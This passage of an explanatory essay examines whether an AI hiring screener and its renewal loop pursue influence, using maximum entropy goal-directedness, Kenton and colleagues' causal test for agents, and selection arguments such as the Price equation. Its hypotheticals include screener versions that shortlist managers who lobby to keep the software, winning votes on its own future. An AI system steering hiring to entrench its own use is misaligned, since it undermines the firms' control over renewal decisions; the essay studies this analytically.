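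$U$ is the candidate goal, written as a utility function, and $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, meaning how likely it is to make each choice in each situation. $D$ is a decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information the decision can depend on, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. $\Pi_U$ is a set of model policies. For each average level of $U$ that some policy could reach, it contains the most random policy that reaches that level. The formula measures how well the best-predicting model policy predicts the system's choices, then subtracts how well a uniformly random guess would predict them.

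The set covers every level of success because a system can have a goal and be bad at achieving it. The randomness ensures that the model includes no assumptions about the system beyond its goal and how well it achieves that goal.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that goes toward a piece of cheese with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2. The best model policy has the same probabilities, so its average log-probability is $0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 = -0.50$. A coin toss scores $\ln\frac{1}{2} = -0.69$. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would have an MEG of 0.69 nats, the maximum with two options.

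The same numbers apply to a screener that chooses between a use-raising shortlist and a neutral one. If it picks the use-raising shortlist 80% of the time, it scores 0.19 out of 0.69 for influence. If it picks the two shortlists equally often, it scores zero.

The screener also scores 0.69 if it never picks the use-raising shortlist. MEG measures how unlikely it is that a system's results on some goal are accidental, and consistently losing influence is as unlikely to be accidental as consistently gaining it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one can make the score negative whenever the system does worse than random. The sign is essential for questions about influence, because without it a screener that drives its customers away looks as influence-seeking as one that wins them over.

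A system that can't affect an outcome always has zero MEG for it. Suppose a contract fixes next year's share of hires at 20, whichever shortlists the screener picks. Every policy then achieves the same influence, so the only model policy in the set is the most random one, which chooses uniformly. It predicts the screener's choices no better than chance, so MEG is zero even if the screener picks the same kind of shortlist every time.

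MEG is also lower when a goal is easier to reach. MacDermott and colleagues tested it on a grid with a cliff along one edge, using policies that were optimal for reaching a target region. Measured against its own goal, the optimal policy scored 37.8 nats when the target was one square and 18.9 nats when it was four squares long. Likewise, picking a shortlist that would increase the screener's use is poor evidence that increased use is its goal if nearly every available shortlist would have that effect.

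The comparison with chance is a weakness, though, because chance is rarely the best rival explanation. Suppose the screener always picks the shortlist with the higher predicted retention, and this is also the use-raising shortlist in 80% of cases. Its score of 0.19 for influence suggests a weak preference for influence when taken alone, but it scores the full 0.69 for retention. A system can score above zero for many goals it was never trained on, so a score for influence means little without the score for the training objective.

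MEG can also be applied to the choice among versions, since $D$ can be any variable in a causal model and need not belong to a single decision-maker. If firms choose between two versions at each renewal and keep the more influential one 80% of the time, their choice scores 0.19 for influence. It would score the same if they always kept the cheaper version and that version happened to be the more influential one 80% of the time. So MEG, like a score in bits, can't establish the selection claim.

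### When pursuing revenue looks like pursuing influence

A company may want influence only because it brings in money. MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem about such cases, which they call pseudo-terminal goals. Let $D$ be the screener's shortlists, $S$ its influence next year and $T$ the vendor's revenue. If the shortlists and revenue are independent once we know the influence, then

$$\mathrm{MEG}_T(D) \le \mathrm{MEG}_S(D)$$

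Each side uses the utility function over its variable that best predicts the decisions. By the theorem, if shortlists affect revenue only through influence, the screener looks at least as directed at influence as at revenue.

The proof turns any goal about revenue into an equivalent goal about influence. Suppose good revenue is worth 1 and poor revenue 0. If high influence leads to good revenue 90% of the time, we give high influence a value of 0.9. If low influence does so 30% of the time, we give it 0.3. In general,

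$$U^S(s) = \sum_t P(T=t \mid S=s)\, U^T(t)$$

Revenue depends on the shortlists only through influence, so the 90% and 30% are the same whatever the screener does. Every policy therefore has the same expected value under the new goal as under the old one, and the two goals have the same model policies. Any prediction that can be derived from the revenue goal can also be derived from some influence goal, so the best score for influence can't be lower than the best score for revenue.

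The guarantee fails if shortlists can affect revenue directly. Suppose the firms also pay a bonus for accurate shortlists. In half of the choices, the shortlist that raises use still brings in more revenue. In the other half, the neutral shortlist is so much more accurate that the bonus outweighs the revenue lost from lower use. A screener that always picks the more profitable shortlist scores 0.69 for revenue. It scores zero for influence, because it picks the use-raising shortlist only half of the time, and a goal of influence alone gives no reason to choose differently in the two halves.

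With the bonus, $P(T \mid S)$ is no longer fixed, because the same level of influence goes with more revenue when the shortlists are accurate. The guarantee can also fail if the screener bases its shortlists on something that affects revenue other than through influence, such as a firm's budget. For real vendors, several things besides influence probably affect revenue, because customers buy products for their accuracy, speed and price as well as out of habit. So evidence that a product pursues revenue isn't automatically evidence that it pursues influence.

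The theorem counts against the influence goal when it is applied one step earlier in the chain. If shortlists affect the screener's share only through the *number* of hires who stay, the screener must look at least as directed at retention as at influence, and the influence goal can't predict its choices better than the retention goal does. The influence goal can predict them better only if it matters *which* people stay, for instance because managers vote and engineers don't. Choices between equally promising applicants are therefore very informative about which goal predicts better.

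### Whether the score describes the screener

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that none of these numbers measures a property of the system. In their view, a MEG score shows how well a formal model fits the system, and the person measuring it chose the model.

Much of their case depends on what they call granularity. If a mouse goes for the cheese, its goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now or secure it for later. Each added condition gives a different goal, and we can't tell these goals apart by watching the mouse. The screener's goal could likewise be to decide more hires, to decide more hires this year, or to decide more hires than its main rival. All of these may predict the same shortlists.

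This problem appeared in the cliff experiment when the target was four squares long. The policy scored 18.9 for the goal it was optimal for, but about 35 for the goal that fitted it best, because it always headed for the nearest squares, as it would if those were its only target. Similarly, if a screener gains use mainly at three large firms, MEG may be higher for "more hires at those three firms" than for "more influence".

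Rajcic and Søgaard also object that MEG models a single decision-maker whose surroundings don't respond strategically. They argue that the calculation soon becomes intractable when two mice compete for the cheese, because each has to guess what the other will do. This objection matters less for the screener as long as managers vote out of habit, since a habit can be treated as part of the surroundings. It would matter a great deal if firms started choosing their renewal rules based on what they expected the vendor to do.

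Looking inside the system may not settle the question either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that the same goal can take many forms inside a network. But they admit that their classifiers might have been the wrong kind, and an experiment on raw weights doesn't rule out other ways of examining a network.

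Dennett had already answered part of the objection. He says that adopting the intentional stance is a choice, but how well it works is an objective fact. He also accepts that two different sets of beliefs and desires may predict a person's behavior about equally well. There may then be no fact about which set the person has, but it is still a fact that those two sets predict better than the rest. MacDermott and colleagues also limit what they claim for MEG. They describe it as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about goal-directedness, and warn that a low score may only mean that the set omits the right variable.

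This reply works for the score. Performative power also depends on the measurer's choices, but it is still informative about the platform. Likewise, a screener that picks the use-raising shortlist 80% of the time differs from one that picks it half the time, whoever is watching. But the reply doesn't show that the difference amounts to wanting influence, because several other goals may fit just as well. Rajcic and Søgaard would themselves accept the measures as one tool among others, provided that people state their assumptions and use them only in suitable settings.

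*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) shows how many goals can fit a system's behavior. It describes a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every possible series of inputs. The theorist may attribute a goal to the system, along with a belief about the kind of world it is in, if the system's behavior would give it the best possible chance of reaching the goal in such a world. The believed world doesn't have to resemble the real one.

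McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial. They also prove that a goal and belief can pin down a system's behavior completely, so that no other behavior would do as well, for all deterministic systems and only those. A deterministic system always responds to the same history in the same way. The proof uses an attribution much like the one in Dennett's lectern example. We can say that any deterministic screener believes it must issue exactly the shortlists it does issue, and that a single departure would ruin its chances for good.

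McGregor and colleagues show that watching for longer doesn't eliminate such attributions. If one is permissible now, an updated version will still be permissible after the system's next input and output. The update works much like ordinary learning from evidence, except that it also assumes the goal hasn't yet been reached. They describe their result as a challenge to tests like the one from Orseau and colleagues, because fitting some goal can't distinguish agents from other systems. McGregor's group also says that its framework can't rank attributions as better or worse, and suspects that limits on a system's memory and reasoning may eventually provide a way to do so.

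The measures avoid this problem by limiting which goals can be considered. Orseau and colleagues allow only four balloons as goals, and MacDermott and colleagues fix the environment and advise against goals that concern the system's own actions. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a more general restriction, that a system really has a pattern only if a short program can translate the system's states into it. The lectern-like attribution would probably fail this test because it has to list everything the screener does. "It favors applicants likely to stay" would probably pass, and "It wants more influence" might, but for that one the program would also need to connect the shortlists to promotions, votes and contracts.

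Dennett's discussion of the thermostat suggests another restriction, which counts against saying that the screener has influence as a goal. The mechanism in a simple thermostat could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are barely about temperature. They become more definitely about temperature as the device gains more ways to sense and change it. The screener takes in résumés and retention records but no data about votes, contracts or its own share of hires, and the vendor could use the same software to pick tenants likely to stay in their apartments. By Dennett's standard, we have good reason to say that the screener predicts who will stay and very little reason to say that it seeks influence.

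Firms choosing among versions have more information, since they know which contracts they renew. But the goal would have to predict their choices better than price, satisfaction and habit do. The adaptation claim offers the clearest test of this. If the firms take away the managers' votes, habit predicts that the share will stop growing, while a goal of influence predicts that growth will resume by another route.

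MEG can't make that comparison from past behavior. As MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge, it measures how well a goal predicts a system's behavior under the conditions tested, and a false goal can predict well there if it happens to coincide with the true one. A screener that favors management experience and one that tries to please whoever votes would get identical scores as long as managers did the voting. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that the two goals might be distinguished by looking at how behavior changes under interventions, as Zachary Kenton and colleagues do in their causal definition of an agent.

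## The view that the loop must change course when its effects change

A screener's behavior after someone else gets the vote could show whether it seeks to be used more or merely favors management experience. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of response to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A policy is the rule by which the system chooses actions from what it observes.

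Kenton and colleagues contrast a firm with a rock. The firm sets its price to maximize profit, and it would probably set a different price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, so it reduces the flow of water as well as anything could, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. They use the rock to criticize the agent-or-device calculation by Orseau and colleagues, which uses only a system's actual behavior and so might count the rock as an agent.

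A screener whose shortlists happen to win renewals could be like the rock. To find out, someone has to change what wins renewals and see whether the shortlists change in response.

### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues explain their method with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right ($D$), but the floor is icy. It reaches the square it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips to the opposite one, which gives its position ($X$). The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility ($U$) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. If it goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

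$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

If the mouse goes left, its chance is 0.30. When someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left ($q = 0.1$), the two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change will go left.

The choice, the position and the utility are *object-level variables*, which take a value in each trial. Each has a *mechanism variable* that describes how its value comes about: the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness $p$ and the cheese's location $q$. Pushing the mouse into the left square once changes only its position in that trial, and the mouse has no chance to adapt. Making the ice more slippery in every trial changes a mechanism, and the mouse can learn from earlier trials. Kenton and colleagues look at the decision rule the mouse has settled on after this learning.

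A mechanized causal graph shows both kinds of variable. It has an arrow from one mechanism to another if changing the first, with all the others held fixed, changes the second. There are arrows from the ice and the cheese to the mouse's decision rule, but there is no arrow from the width of the pipe to the rock's size.

Further experiments show what the arrows mean. Suppose someone hands out the cheese at random, so that getting it no longer depends on where the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops responding to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. If someone carries the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses, it should also stop responding to the cheese's location, because its choice makes no difference. If its decision rule kept changing anyway, something other than the effects of its choice would have to be causing the change. Kenton and colleagues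 identify a goal and a decision by an arrow that passes both checks. The decision rule must respond to the goal even when nothing further depends on the goal, and must stop responding when the decision has no effects.

A change can also be too small to reveal anything. If $p$ falls from 0.75 to 0.6, going right still succeeds 58% of the time, so a mouse that keeps going right has not failed the test.

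### Thermostats and frozen policies

People count as agents under this definition, since they usually act differently when they learn that their actions have different consequences. A thermostat on its own doesn't count, because if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But designers who knew that the heater cooled the room would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent.

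Kenton and colleagues treat machine learning the same way. A policy that developers have trained and then frozen is generally not an agent, because it will not adapt when its actions start to have different effects. The training process is an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They think this is an important insight about simple agents, which often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

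A frozen policy can still respond usefully to changes in its inputs. A mouse with the fixed rule "go wherever you see the cheese" will go left when the cheese is on the left. Similarly, a frozen screener could change its shortlists if its inputs included the firms' voting rules. The screener in the example receives only résumés, so once frozen it can't detect who votes.

One of their examples is a recommender that uses a model of the user to maximize *predicted* clicks. Earlier researchers had argued that such a system has no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on how the user model was made. If developers fitted it to past clicks, a change in how recommendations affect people will change the data, then the user model, and then the recommendations. They conclude that such a system can be said to influence people in a goal-directed way.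 Its goal is still predicted clicks, though, and nothing in the example makes it respond to whether the platform keeps using it.

### Rerouting the vote

We can test whether the screener's loop responds that way by changing which shortlists lead to renewal. Suppose the screener makes 100 choices between two applicants who are equally likely to stay, one who will probably become a manager and one who will probably become a recruiter. Version A handles 50 of these choices and picks the likely manager 90% of the time, B handles 30 and does so 40% of the time, and C handles 20 and does so 65% of the time. Together they pick the likely manager 70 times (45 + 12 + 13).

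The firms now move the renewal vote from managers to recruiters and let the loop run for several years. B has passed more future recruiters than A, and people tend to vote for the version that picked them, so B wins more renewals. If A ends up making 20 of the 100 choices, B 60 and C 20, the loop picks the future manager only 55 times (18 + 24 + 13). The loop's decision rule has moved toward the new route because B now makes more of the decisions, even though none of the versions has changed its preferences.

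The fall from 70 to 55 could have other causes, so the test needs controls. In one control, the loop is frozen, so the vendor stops retraining and the firms keep every version at its original share. In another, the firms make an irrelevant change, such as moving the managers' vote from spring to autumn.

A third control is based on the mouse whose choices have no effect. The firms transfer the vote, but all contracts renew automatically for the next few years. This control matters because recruiters might stay longer once they have more say in the firm. Retraining on retention records would then favor future recruiters even if the shortlists had no effect on renewals.

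| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Only the loop with real votes moves toward future recruiters | The loop responds to what gets its versions renewed |
| The frozen copy moves too | The applicants have changed, or the model has information about the vote |
| The loop with automatic renewal moves too | Retraining is following something else, such as retention |
| The loop moves after the irrelevant change | It drifts, or reacts to any disruption |
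| Nothing moves | The loop didn't respond to this change in the time allowed |

The first result would support the adaptation claim, because the managers' route closed and the loop started using another. The last would be weaker evidence against it, because there may have been no version that favored future recruiters, or the firms may have needed more years to notice a difference. Kenton and colleagues say that their method finds a decision only if the available changes would make a different policy better and the system can respond to them. In the abstract of the published version, *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, they likewise claim to discover agents only "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

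Even the first result would not show that the loop pursues the *screener's* influence rather than renewals for particular versions. We can separate the two in the same way as the mouse's position and the cheese. Suppose the firms agree to send the screener 20 of every 100 jobs regardless of which versions they renew. The votes no longer affect the screener's total share, but they still determine which versions survive, so B should still replace A. The loop would therefore be responding to which versions are renewed, and any growth in the screener's total would be a by-product. A claim about version B's influence would be easier to defend, since B decides more hires each time it replaces A.

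### Borrowed agency and the boundary of the loop

Suppose an employee of the vendor hears that recruiters now have the vote and raises the weight on recruiting experience. The loop would pass the test quickly, but only because a person noticed the change and acted on it. If the loop includes the vendor's staff, it can rely on their agency to pass, just as the thermostat relies on its designers'.

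Leaving these people out of the model doesn't solve the problem. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermometer. Suppose a model includes the designer's blueprint, the finished thermometer and whether its readings are correct. The blueprint counts as a decision and correct readings as its goal, because the designer would draw a different blueprint if people measured temperature on a different scale. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer itself counts as the decision. Similarly, if the vendor's staff keep adjusting the screener but our model leaves them out, the screener will seem to adapt by itself.

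An informative test keeps these people in the loop but holds their deliberate choices fixed. The vendor's staff keep the same training target and don't find out who votes. The firms keep the same renewal rule, such as a simple majority, and nobody chooses a version in order to increase the screener's share. Recruiters can still vote out of habit, and their votes determine which versions the firms keep.

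Fixing the results of the votes as well would go too far, as another of Kenton and colleagues' examples shows. In an actor-critic learning system, a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor uses those predictions to choose what to do. The actor adapts only through the critic, so if actions start to have different effects but the critic stays fixed, the actor behaves as before. Yet the two together pursue reward, and Kenton and colleagues say that a simpler model with a single agent is also accurate. In the screener's loop, the versions resemble the actor because they don't respond directly to who votes. The loop can respond only through the firms' keeping some versions and dropping others.

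In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) justify the simpler model, which they say Kenton and colleagues had not done. They count a group as one agent if a high-level model with a single agent faithfully captures the detailed model of the group's members. They also use this idea to measure how far different voting mechanisms turn a set of voters into a collective agent, so it could apply to the firms' renewal votes.

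Jørgensen and colleagues warn that anything counts as an agent if we allow goals that every outcome satisfies equally. An agent is therefore non-trivial only if its behavior differs between at least two situations, which is what the rerouting test checks. They also report a proof that non-trivial agency cannot emerge at higher levels of abstraction. If the result applies here, treating unresponsive parts as one larger system can't make them a non-trivial agent. A loop that passes the test must contain something that responds, and if people's deliberate choices are held fixed, the best candidate is the yearly change in the mix of versions.

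### Whether there is a right boundary

In a comment on zac_kenton's *Discovering Agents* (2022), a forum summary of the paper, Ryan Carey doubts that the definition can identify agents in the physical world. Someone must first decide what counts as a policy and what merely influences one, he notes. He asks whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and suspects that such questions have no objectively right answer. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, agrees that the method depends on dividing up the variables, but replies that a repeated situation divides them naturally, because what happens in each round is object-level and whatever carries over between rounds belongs to the mechanisms. The screener's loop fits this fairly well, since shortlists and votes happen every year and the mix of versions carries over to the next.

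Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend Carey's doubt to every part of agency. They argue that a system's boundary, the source of its actions, its goals and its capacity to adapt all depend on choices by the observer. A fixed policy can count as adaptive because its output varies with its input, or as non-adaptive because it always gives the same output for the same input. A frozen screener is adaptive in the first sense because it treats different résumés differently, but this kind of adaptation is unrelated to renewals.

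*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that on such a view agency is no longer an objective feature of a system, and proposes looking at how the system processes information instead. Another way to avoid an arbitrary boundary is to require that the system maintain its own. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019) mentions a definition on which an agent defines and maintains its own stable causal borders and can perform actions that originate within it. A living cell might meet this definition, but the screener's loop probably would not, because contracts and employment rules determine which firms and voters belong to it.

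The objection from frames does less damage to the rerouting test than to a general theory of agency. Once we specify which people are in the loop and which of their choices are fixed, it is a matter of fact whether the loop picks 70 future managers or 55. Someone who draws a wider boundary may get a different result, but they are testing a different claim. The objection does show that any claim that "the loop" adapts must specify whose choices the loop includes.

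### Adaptation by trial and removal

The loop in the example changes over years by losing versions that fail to win votes. Kenton and colleagues' definition allows this. One of their examples is a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. Its policy in the second round depends on what it picked in the first round and what reward followed. If we leave the first round out of the graph, an arrow runs directly from the way rewards work to the policy. The firms' yearly choice among versions has the same structure, with votes in place of rewards.

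Everitt accepts even slower cases. In his reply to Carey, he traces the spinal reflex to "an agentic decision by evolution", because people with a different evolutionary history would have different reflexes. He is also interested in what he calls "proper agents", which can adapt without a new round of evolution, design or training. He thinks a person is one, but an ant probably isn't quite. A single version of the screener clearly isn't, because adjusting to the new voters takes a change in the mix.

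In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat this as a difference of degree. They use Dennett's classification of agents into those that adapt by evolution, experience, planning and learning from others. A person who notices the cold puts on a coat, whereas a species may grow warmer fur over many generations. They suggest measuring how quickly and how effectively a system adapts to changes on different timescales. If the firms moved the vote to a different group every six months but renewed contracts once a year, a loop that works by trial and removal would always lag behind, while a vendor's employee could keep up.

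Other definitions would exclude the loop at any speed. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on Kenton and colleagues' definition but also requires that a system be able to represent how actions relate to outcomes. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that the ability to model what would happen if it acted differently is the essential property of an agent. Firms kept the versions of the screener that passed more recruiters, but nothing in the loop models what would happen if the screener passed more of them.

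Butlin (2022) distinguishes reinforcement learning, which can produce systems that exploit the effects of their outputs on what they encounter next, from supervised learning, which only improves the output for each individual input. The vendor's retraining of the screener is supervised learning, since it uses records of who stayed to predict who will stay. So retraining alone gives little reason to expect a response to the vote, and a pass would more likely come from the choice among versions.

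Trial and removal should count as adaptation because the loop's decision rule changes in response to changes in the shortlists' effects, which is the condition that separates the firm from the rock. A definition of planning could reasonably require a model of outcomes. Requiring one for adaptation would make the adaptation claim false by definition for every loop without agency, but the claim is meant to be testable by experiment.

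### Whether a loop that passes is still agency-free

If Kenton and colleagues' definition is right, a loop that passes the test is an agent, and "agency-free" seems to be the wrong description for it. The conflict is partly verbal, because "agency-free" only rules out a component that plans to gain influence. A loop can move from 70 future managers to 55 without such a plan, so it can be an agent by the causal definition and still be agency-free in this sense.

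Roman Leventov, in a comment on the LessWrong version of *Discovering Agents*, suggests that the word "agent" causes much of the trouble because readers already have their own ideas of what it means. He would prefer "consequentialist", and he expects most people to find it strange that a system and the process that created it could together be one agent. The screener's loop, for example, would be an agent made up of software, contracts and the voting habits of people who may never have met.

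Leventov also denies that the method can find agents in real data, because a modeler often can't intervene on a mechanism and has to guess what it is. Everitt replies that the experiment is valuable mainly because someone could run it in principle, which helps make an informal argument precise. The screener is an easier case than most, since the firms can change who votes. Holding everyone's deliberate choices fixed for several years would be much harder.

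Passing this test would not show that the loop has every feature of a more familiar agent. MacDermott and colleagues describe content recommenders as somewhat goal-directed but without any drive to preserve themselves. They add that evolution probably selected for several features of agency at once, while artificial systems need not face much evolutionary pressure. Contract renewals put some selection pressure on the screener's versions, so the versions that remain may be good at getting renewed even though none of them has a drive to survive. A firm that takes the vote away from managers therefore can't conclude that the growth will stop just because there is no planner.

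## The view that a loop can be selected for gaining influence

A screener could become good at getting renewed without anyone wanting it to have more influence. On the evolutionary view, a loop can be said to optimize for its own influence if it has its decision rules because past selection favored influence. The loop doesn't have to respond if someone transfers the vote tomorrow, because the view is about what past rounds of selection favored.

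### Reasons that nobody has

Ants carry their dead out of the nest. *Nature's Mind* (2005), a post on a philosophy blog, explains that they are only reacting to a chemical cue and have no concept of death or hygiene. Yet the behavior keeps the nest clean, and that seems to be the reason for it. The post quotes Dennett on who recognized this reason: "Who else but Mother Nature herself? That is to say: nobody." Dennett calls such reasons free-floating rationales. "Mother Nature" is a figure of speech, and some philosophers, such as Samir Okasha, are warier of talking about selection as if it were an agent.

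Dennett holds that the world began with causes alone and that evolution brought purposes into it. According to Rouse's *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons*, Dennett locates this change in the cycles by which organisms reproduce and sustain their lineages. We can explain why a rock lasts for a million years only by its causes, but we can explain what an organism does both by its causes and by its place in the cycle that keeps producing organisms like it.

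Version C of the screener might have a free-floating rationale too. Suppose the managers it picks tend to argue for wider use of the software, which leads to more contracts and keeps C's rule in use. That would be a reason for the rule, even though the vendor and the firms don't know about it and the model doesn't represent it. But if the firms would have kept C whatever its managers thought, the managers' support doesn't explain why the rule is still in use.

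### What selection requires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes Darwin's version of the process. Members of a population vary and pass on some of that variation to their descendants, and the struggle for existence favors variations that help their bearers survive and reproduce. Darwin compared this to breeders choosing which animals to mate. He also noticed that breeders who simply keep their best dogs can change a breed over the years without intending to, which he called unconscious selection. Firms that renew the software they like can change software in much the same way.

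The biologist Richard Lewontin stated the requirements for natural selection without mentioning genes. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) lists them as variation, retention (later versions tend to resemble earlier ones) and differential fitness (some variants spread faster than others). The screener can meet all three. It has three versions, the vendor retrains them instead of starting again each year, and the firms may expand their use of one version faster than another.

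These conditions are easy to meet, and meeting them shows little about *which* trait is responsible. In an appendix, Hendrycks gives a more careful statement, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. A trait must correlate with leaving more copies or more information behind, partly because of what the trait itself causes. The screener's yearly figures can show that a trait correlates with growth, but not that the trait helps cause it.

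### The Price equation applied to the screener

George Price's equation describes how the average of any trait changes when some members of a population grow more than others:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{E(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here $z$ is the trait, $w$ is the growth factor, and the bars mark averages. The first term is the effect of some versions growing faster than others. The second is the effect of changes within each version, such as those retraining might cause. Each average weights each version by its share of the screener's decisions.

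For the screener, the trait is the share of a version's shortlisted managers who favor wider use of the software. Suppose the figures are as follows.

| Version | Hires decided in year 1 | Trait | Growth factor | Hires decided in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| C | 4 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Total | 20 | | | 23.2 |

The average trait in the first year is $0.5(0.2) + 0.3(0.5) + 0.2(0.8) = 0.410$. The average growth factor is $0.5(1.0) + 0.3(1.2) + 0.2(1.5) = 1.16$, which is the rise from 20 hires to 23.2. The covariance is the average of growth times trait, minus the product of the two averages:

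$$\mathrm{Cov}(w, z) = 0.520 - 1.16 \times 0.410 = 0.0444$$

If the versions don't change, the second term is zero. The average trait then rises by $0.0444 / 1.16 = 0.038$, from 0.410 to 0.448. It rises because C now makes about 26% of the screener's decisions, up from 20%, while A makes about 43%, down from 50%, even though no version has become more likely to pick supporters of the software.

If all three versions had grown by 16%, the total would have been the same, but the covariance would have been zero and the average trait would have stayed at 0.410. The equation therefore measures how growth varied with the trait, which the screener's total does not.

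Retraining could cancel the effect. Suppose C's trait falls from 0.8 to 0.6 during the year because the new retention records happen to favor a different sort of applicant. The second term is then $0.2 \times 1.5 \times (-0.2) / 1.16 = -0.052$, and the average trait falls to 0.397 even though the firms' choices still push it upward. Selection can therefore build on a trait only if the vendor's yearly update preserves enough of it.

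If the growth factors stayed the same for another year, the average trait would reach 0.489, and after many years it would approach 0.8. It could never exceed 0.8 without a new version, because selecting among three fixed rules doesn't create new ones. Retraining might supply new versions, but it optimizes for predicting who will stay, so it would produce a version that was better at winning supporters only by accident.

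### Sober's sorting toy

A toy described by the philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates what is still missing. It is a container of balls with several disks inside, and the holes in the disks get smaller from top to bottom. The large balls are red, the medium ones yellow and the small ones green. If someone turns the toy upside down and then back again, shaking it each time, the green balls end up at the bottom and the red ones stay at the top.

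Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, uses a toy that sorts balls to illustrate the difference between selection *of* and selection *for*. Only the small balls fall through the toy's holes, and the small balls are also the green ones, so the toy selects both small balls and green balls. But Sober says that there is selection *for* size only, because size causes a ball to fall through. He also uses hearts as a biological example. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals with hearts do better than animals without them only because of the pumping.

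The managers' views could be like the color of the balls. Suppose the three versions also differ in accuracy, measured as the share of the people they pick who stay for at least a year. Accuracy is 70% for A, 76% for B and 85% for C, which fits the growth factors perfectly, since every three extra points go with an extra 0.1 of growth. If we run the Price equation on accuracy instead, the average rises from 74.8% to 75.7%. The equation works equally well for both traits, and it would also work for the brightness of the vendor's logo if C's happened to be the brightest.

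Chance could also produce the pattern. There are only six possible orders of growth for three versions, so the order would match that of their managers' enthusiasm in one case out of six even if the managers' views had no effect.

Sober is responding to Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, who deny that a mindless process can favor one of two traits that always occur together. He argues that "selection for" a trait means only that having the trait causes greater reproductive success. This is an ordinary causal claim, which people can test by experiment.

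### Equal accuracy, different managers

Geneticists separate the effects of two genes that always occur together by disabling one, then the other, then both. The vendor could similarly build two extra versions of the software. One would be as accurate as C but pick managers with the same opinions of the software as those A picks, and the other would be as accurate as A but pick managers with the same opinions as those C picks. This requires enough applicants who are equally likely to stay but have different opinions of the software. The vendor would then assign the four versions to firms at random, since otherwise firms that were about to expand anyway might all choose the same one.

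| Accuracy | Managers who favor wider use | Growth if only accuracy matters | Growth if only managers' views matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 85% | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 70% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Only the middle rows can separate the two explanations, since the top and bottom rows are C and A as they already are. The result might also be mixed. If the second version grew by a factor of 1.3 and the third by 1.2, accuracy would be adding 0.3 and the managers' views 0.2, so there would be selection for both.

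Planning this experiment doesn't add a planner to the loop being studied. As Sober says of biologists, people with minds can use manipulation to learn about a mindless process. A bigger limitation is that the experiment shows only what the firms' renewals favor now. C may have won its earlier contracts for some other reason.

Accuracy raises the number of hires C decides, so if accuracy causes the growth, the firms are still favoring a trait that increases C's influence. One could object that this is enough to make the selection claim true, but that standard is too weak. The growth factor here is growth in influence, so every trait that helps a version spread would meet it, including a low price.

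Sober defines a trait as an adaptation for doing something if it evolved because there was selection for it, and there was selection for it because it did that thing. Under this definition, accuracy could be an adaptation for finding people who stay, while picking supporters could be an adaptation for winning votes on the screener's own future. Both raise C's influence, but only the second is close to what people mean when they worry that a loop optimizes for its own influence.

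### Functions that come from a history of selection

Some philosophers would go further and say winning votes could be what C's rule is *for*. On a selected-effect account, a trait's function is the past effect that explains why the trait is still around. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed two of the best-known accounts. Neander's is mainly about what biologists mean when they say what an organ is for. Millikan extends hers to words and customs, which people keep reproducing because of their effects. She also thinks such functions are less open to rival interpretations than the goals we attribute from Dennett's intentional stance, because what selection favored is a historical fact.

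Something with a function in this sense can fail to perform it, as a heart does when it can't pump. A ball that stops halfway down a hill hasn't failed, because it has no such function. If the firms kept C because its managers argued for wider use, and next year's managers turn against the software, C's rule is failing at its function.

But functions also depend on the past, which can seem odd. C's rule doesn't have the function of winning votes in its first year, because the firms haven't yet kept it for anything. If another vendor wrote the same rule by accident and started selling it tomorrow, the rule would pick the same people and might spread just as fast, but winning votes wouldn't be its function. Someone who wants to know what the new product will do should ask about its effects rather than its function.

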